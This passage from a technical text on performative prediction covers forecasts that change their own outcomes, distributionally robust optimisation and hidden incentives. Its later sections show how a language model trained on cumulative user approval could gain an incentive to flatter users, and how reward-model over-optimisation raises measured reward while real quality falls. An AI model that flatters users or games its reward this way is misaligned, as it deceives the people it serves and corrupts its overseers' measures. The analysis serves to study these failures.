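The optimal policy widens the gap from 0.4 to 0.6 because extreme outcomes are easier to predict. Even a perfect estimate of a 70% default rate has a squared-error risk of 0.21, compared with 0.16 for an 80% rate. The optimal policy's forecasts are also further from the true default rates than the stable policy's. It forecasts 90% for a group that defaults at 80%. This error adds 0.01 to the risk, but the exaggerated forecast raises the default rate to a level that is easier to predict.

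When forecasts are self-defeating, the incentive is reversed. In the earlier school example, where ε is −0.25, ordinary training forecasts a 70% risk of failing to graduate for the weaker group, and 65% fail after receiving help. The performatively optimal policy forecasts only 63%, because understating the risk makes the outcomes easier to predict. The group then gets less help, and 67% fail.

DRO widens the gap less in the lending example, but only because it produces weaker forecasts. In the school example, the same policy of θ = 0.1 would leave 67.5% of the weaker group failing, more than under either other policy. DRO can also cause harmful shifts, as when the lender raised a single forecast from 20% to 30% and defaults rose in response. Its smaller influence on the coin is therefore not guaranteed in other settings.

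### Hidden incentives

A learner can have an incentive to steer its population without acting on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study shifts that a learning system causes in its own data. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if it would improve measured performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would tend to acquire the behaviour, given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. A myopic algorithm, which ignores later consequences, can hide an incentive that is present.

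These distinctions make experiments hard to interpret. If a recommender does not drive away the users it predicts badly, the incentive may be hidden, or the recommender may be unable to predict who will leave. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed very simple environments, which they call unit tests, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

Ordinary retraining hides the incentive in the coin example, because each round treats the recorded population as fixed. It still widens the gap to 0.53, but widening it further would not lower the risk on the recorded population. Live trials, a common way of choosing between models, can reveal the incentive again. Suppose the lender has settled on the stable policy and a colleague proposes θ = 0.4. On existing records, the new policy's risk is 0.197 and the old one's is 0.179, so the lender would reject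 the new one. In a live trial that lasts long enough for applicants to respond, the new policy wins with a risk of 0.170, and it can do so without anyone involved knowing that it won by changing the applicants.

Recommenders have many opportunities to steer their users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently and so makes a click more likely. Whether someone will watch a type of video is hardest to predict if they watch it half the time, and much easier if they watch it 90% of the time. A system rewarded for accurate predictions would therefore benefit if its users' tastes became narrower.

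*Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* gives the example of a political party that chooses its positions to maximise how closely voters agree with it in the long run, when those positions also influence voters' opinions. A party that only adapts moves towards the voters. If it anticipates its influence, it also draws voters towards itself, which improves the objective too.

Language models trained on users' approval could face the same incentive. Suppose that 70% of users approve of an honest correction and 65% approve of flattery, but flattered users approve of 90% of later replies instead of 70%. Training on single replies favours the correction. Training on total approval over ten replies reveals the existing incentive to flatter, because flattery earns an expected 8.75 approvals instead of 7.

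### When outputs leave the reward model's data

Developers often train a reward model on human judgements of a language model's answers, and then train the language model to score highly on it. As training proceeds, the language model may produce answers unlike any that people judged, and its measured reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. This problem, called reward-model over-optimisation, is also a policy-caused shift, but it can occur even if people's judgements stay the same, because training changes the distribution of answers.

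Suppose people judged answers of 100 to 300 words and preferred longer ones, so the reward model adds one point for every 100 words. Beyond 300 words, readers lose interest, and each further 100 words makes an answer one point worse. A 600-word answer gets a reward of 6 but has a true value of 0.

The developer controls the distribution that moves, so it can limit how far the new model's answers drift from those that people judged. A lender has no such control, since it cannot forbid applicants to close their cards. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument used earlier for DRO then bounds the reward model's average error on the new answers. If its root-mean-square error is 0.1 on the original answers, its average error on a distribution within chi-square radius ρ is at most 0.1 × √(1 + ρ).

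One simple way to raise the reward is to generate n answers and keep the one that scores highest. For a continuous reward, this gives 1 + ρ = n²/(2n − 1). The average error is at most 0.15 for the best of 4 answers, 0.29 for the best of 16 and 0.71 for the best of 100. These are worst cases, but they show how a reward model accurate enough for mild selection may be too inaccurate for strong selection.

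A pessimistic reward subtracts a penalty where the reward model is uncertain. In the length example, a penalty of more than one point per 100 words beyond 300 would stop answers from growing, while a smaller penalty would only slow the rise in reward. If readers actually liked answers of up to 500 words, the larger penalty would lose two points of real quality. As with DRO's radius, we cannot determine the right penalty from the judgements already collected, but we could by collecting new judgements of longer answers.

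Pessimism corrects for errors in the reward but does not address the policy's influence on the people who give it. In the flattery example, the reward model may predict users' approval perfectly, in which case a penalty for uncertainty would change nothing. Robust preference optimisation guards against a different mix of preferences, but it also fails to address this influence unless its ambiguity set happens to include the preferences that the model creates.

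### Accurate predictions and better outcomes

A policy can predict well on the population it creates without leaving that population better off. A lender that forecasts the default rate exactly has a squared-error risk of 0.16 if 20% of borrowers default and 0.09 if 90% do. The second population has the lower performative risk and is better by that measure alone, although most of its members are in default.

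DRO does not correct this, because it ranks populations by the same loss. In the coin example, it guards against the two groups becoming more alike, even though that would be an improvement for many purposes.

To take account of people's welfare, the lender has to put it in the objective. In the coin example, the lender could add a penalty of c times the gap between the groups. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, the best policy is θ = 0.4 − 0.5c. With c = 0.6, this gives 0.1, which happens to match the DRO policy. When forecasts are self-defeating, stronger forecasts narrow the gap, and the same penalty gives θ = 0.233. The training data are the same in both cases, so DRO still gives 0.1, which would leave a gap of 0.35 instead of 0.28.

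The gap is only one measure of welfare. A lender might also count refused applicants who would have repaid, or the time and money people spend improving their scores. In the one-feature example, that effort grows with β², so moving from ordinary training to the strategic policy reduces it by about 65%. But the strategic policy was chosen only to predict better, and where manipulation is informative it could just as well increase the effort. The Kenyan experiment also used accuracy as its standard. It measured how well payments matched people's characteristics, not what participants gave up to earn them.
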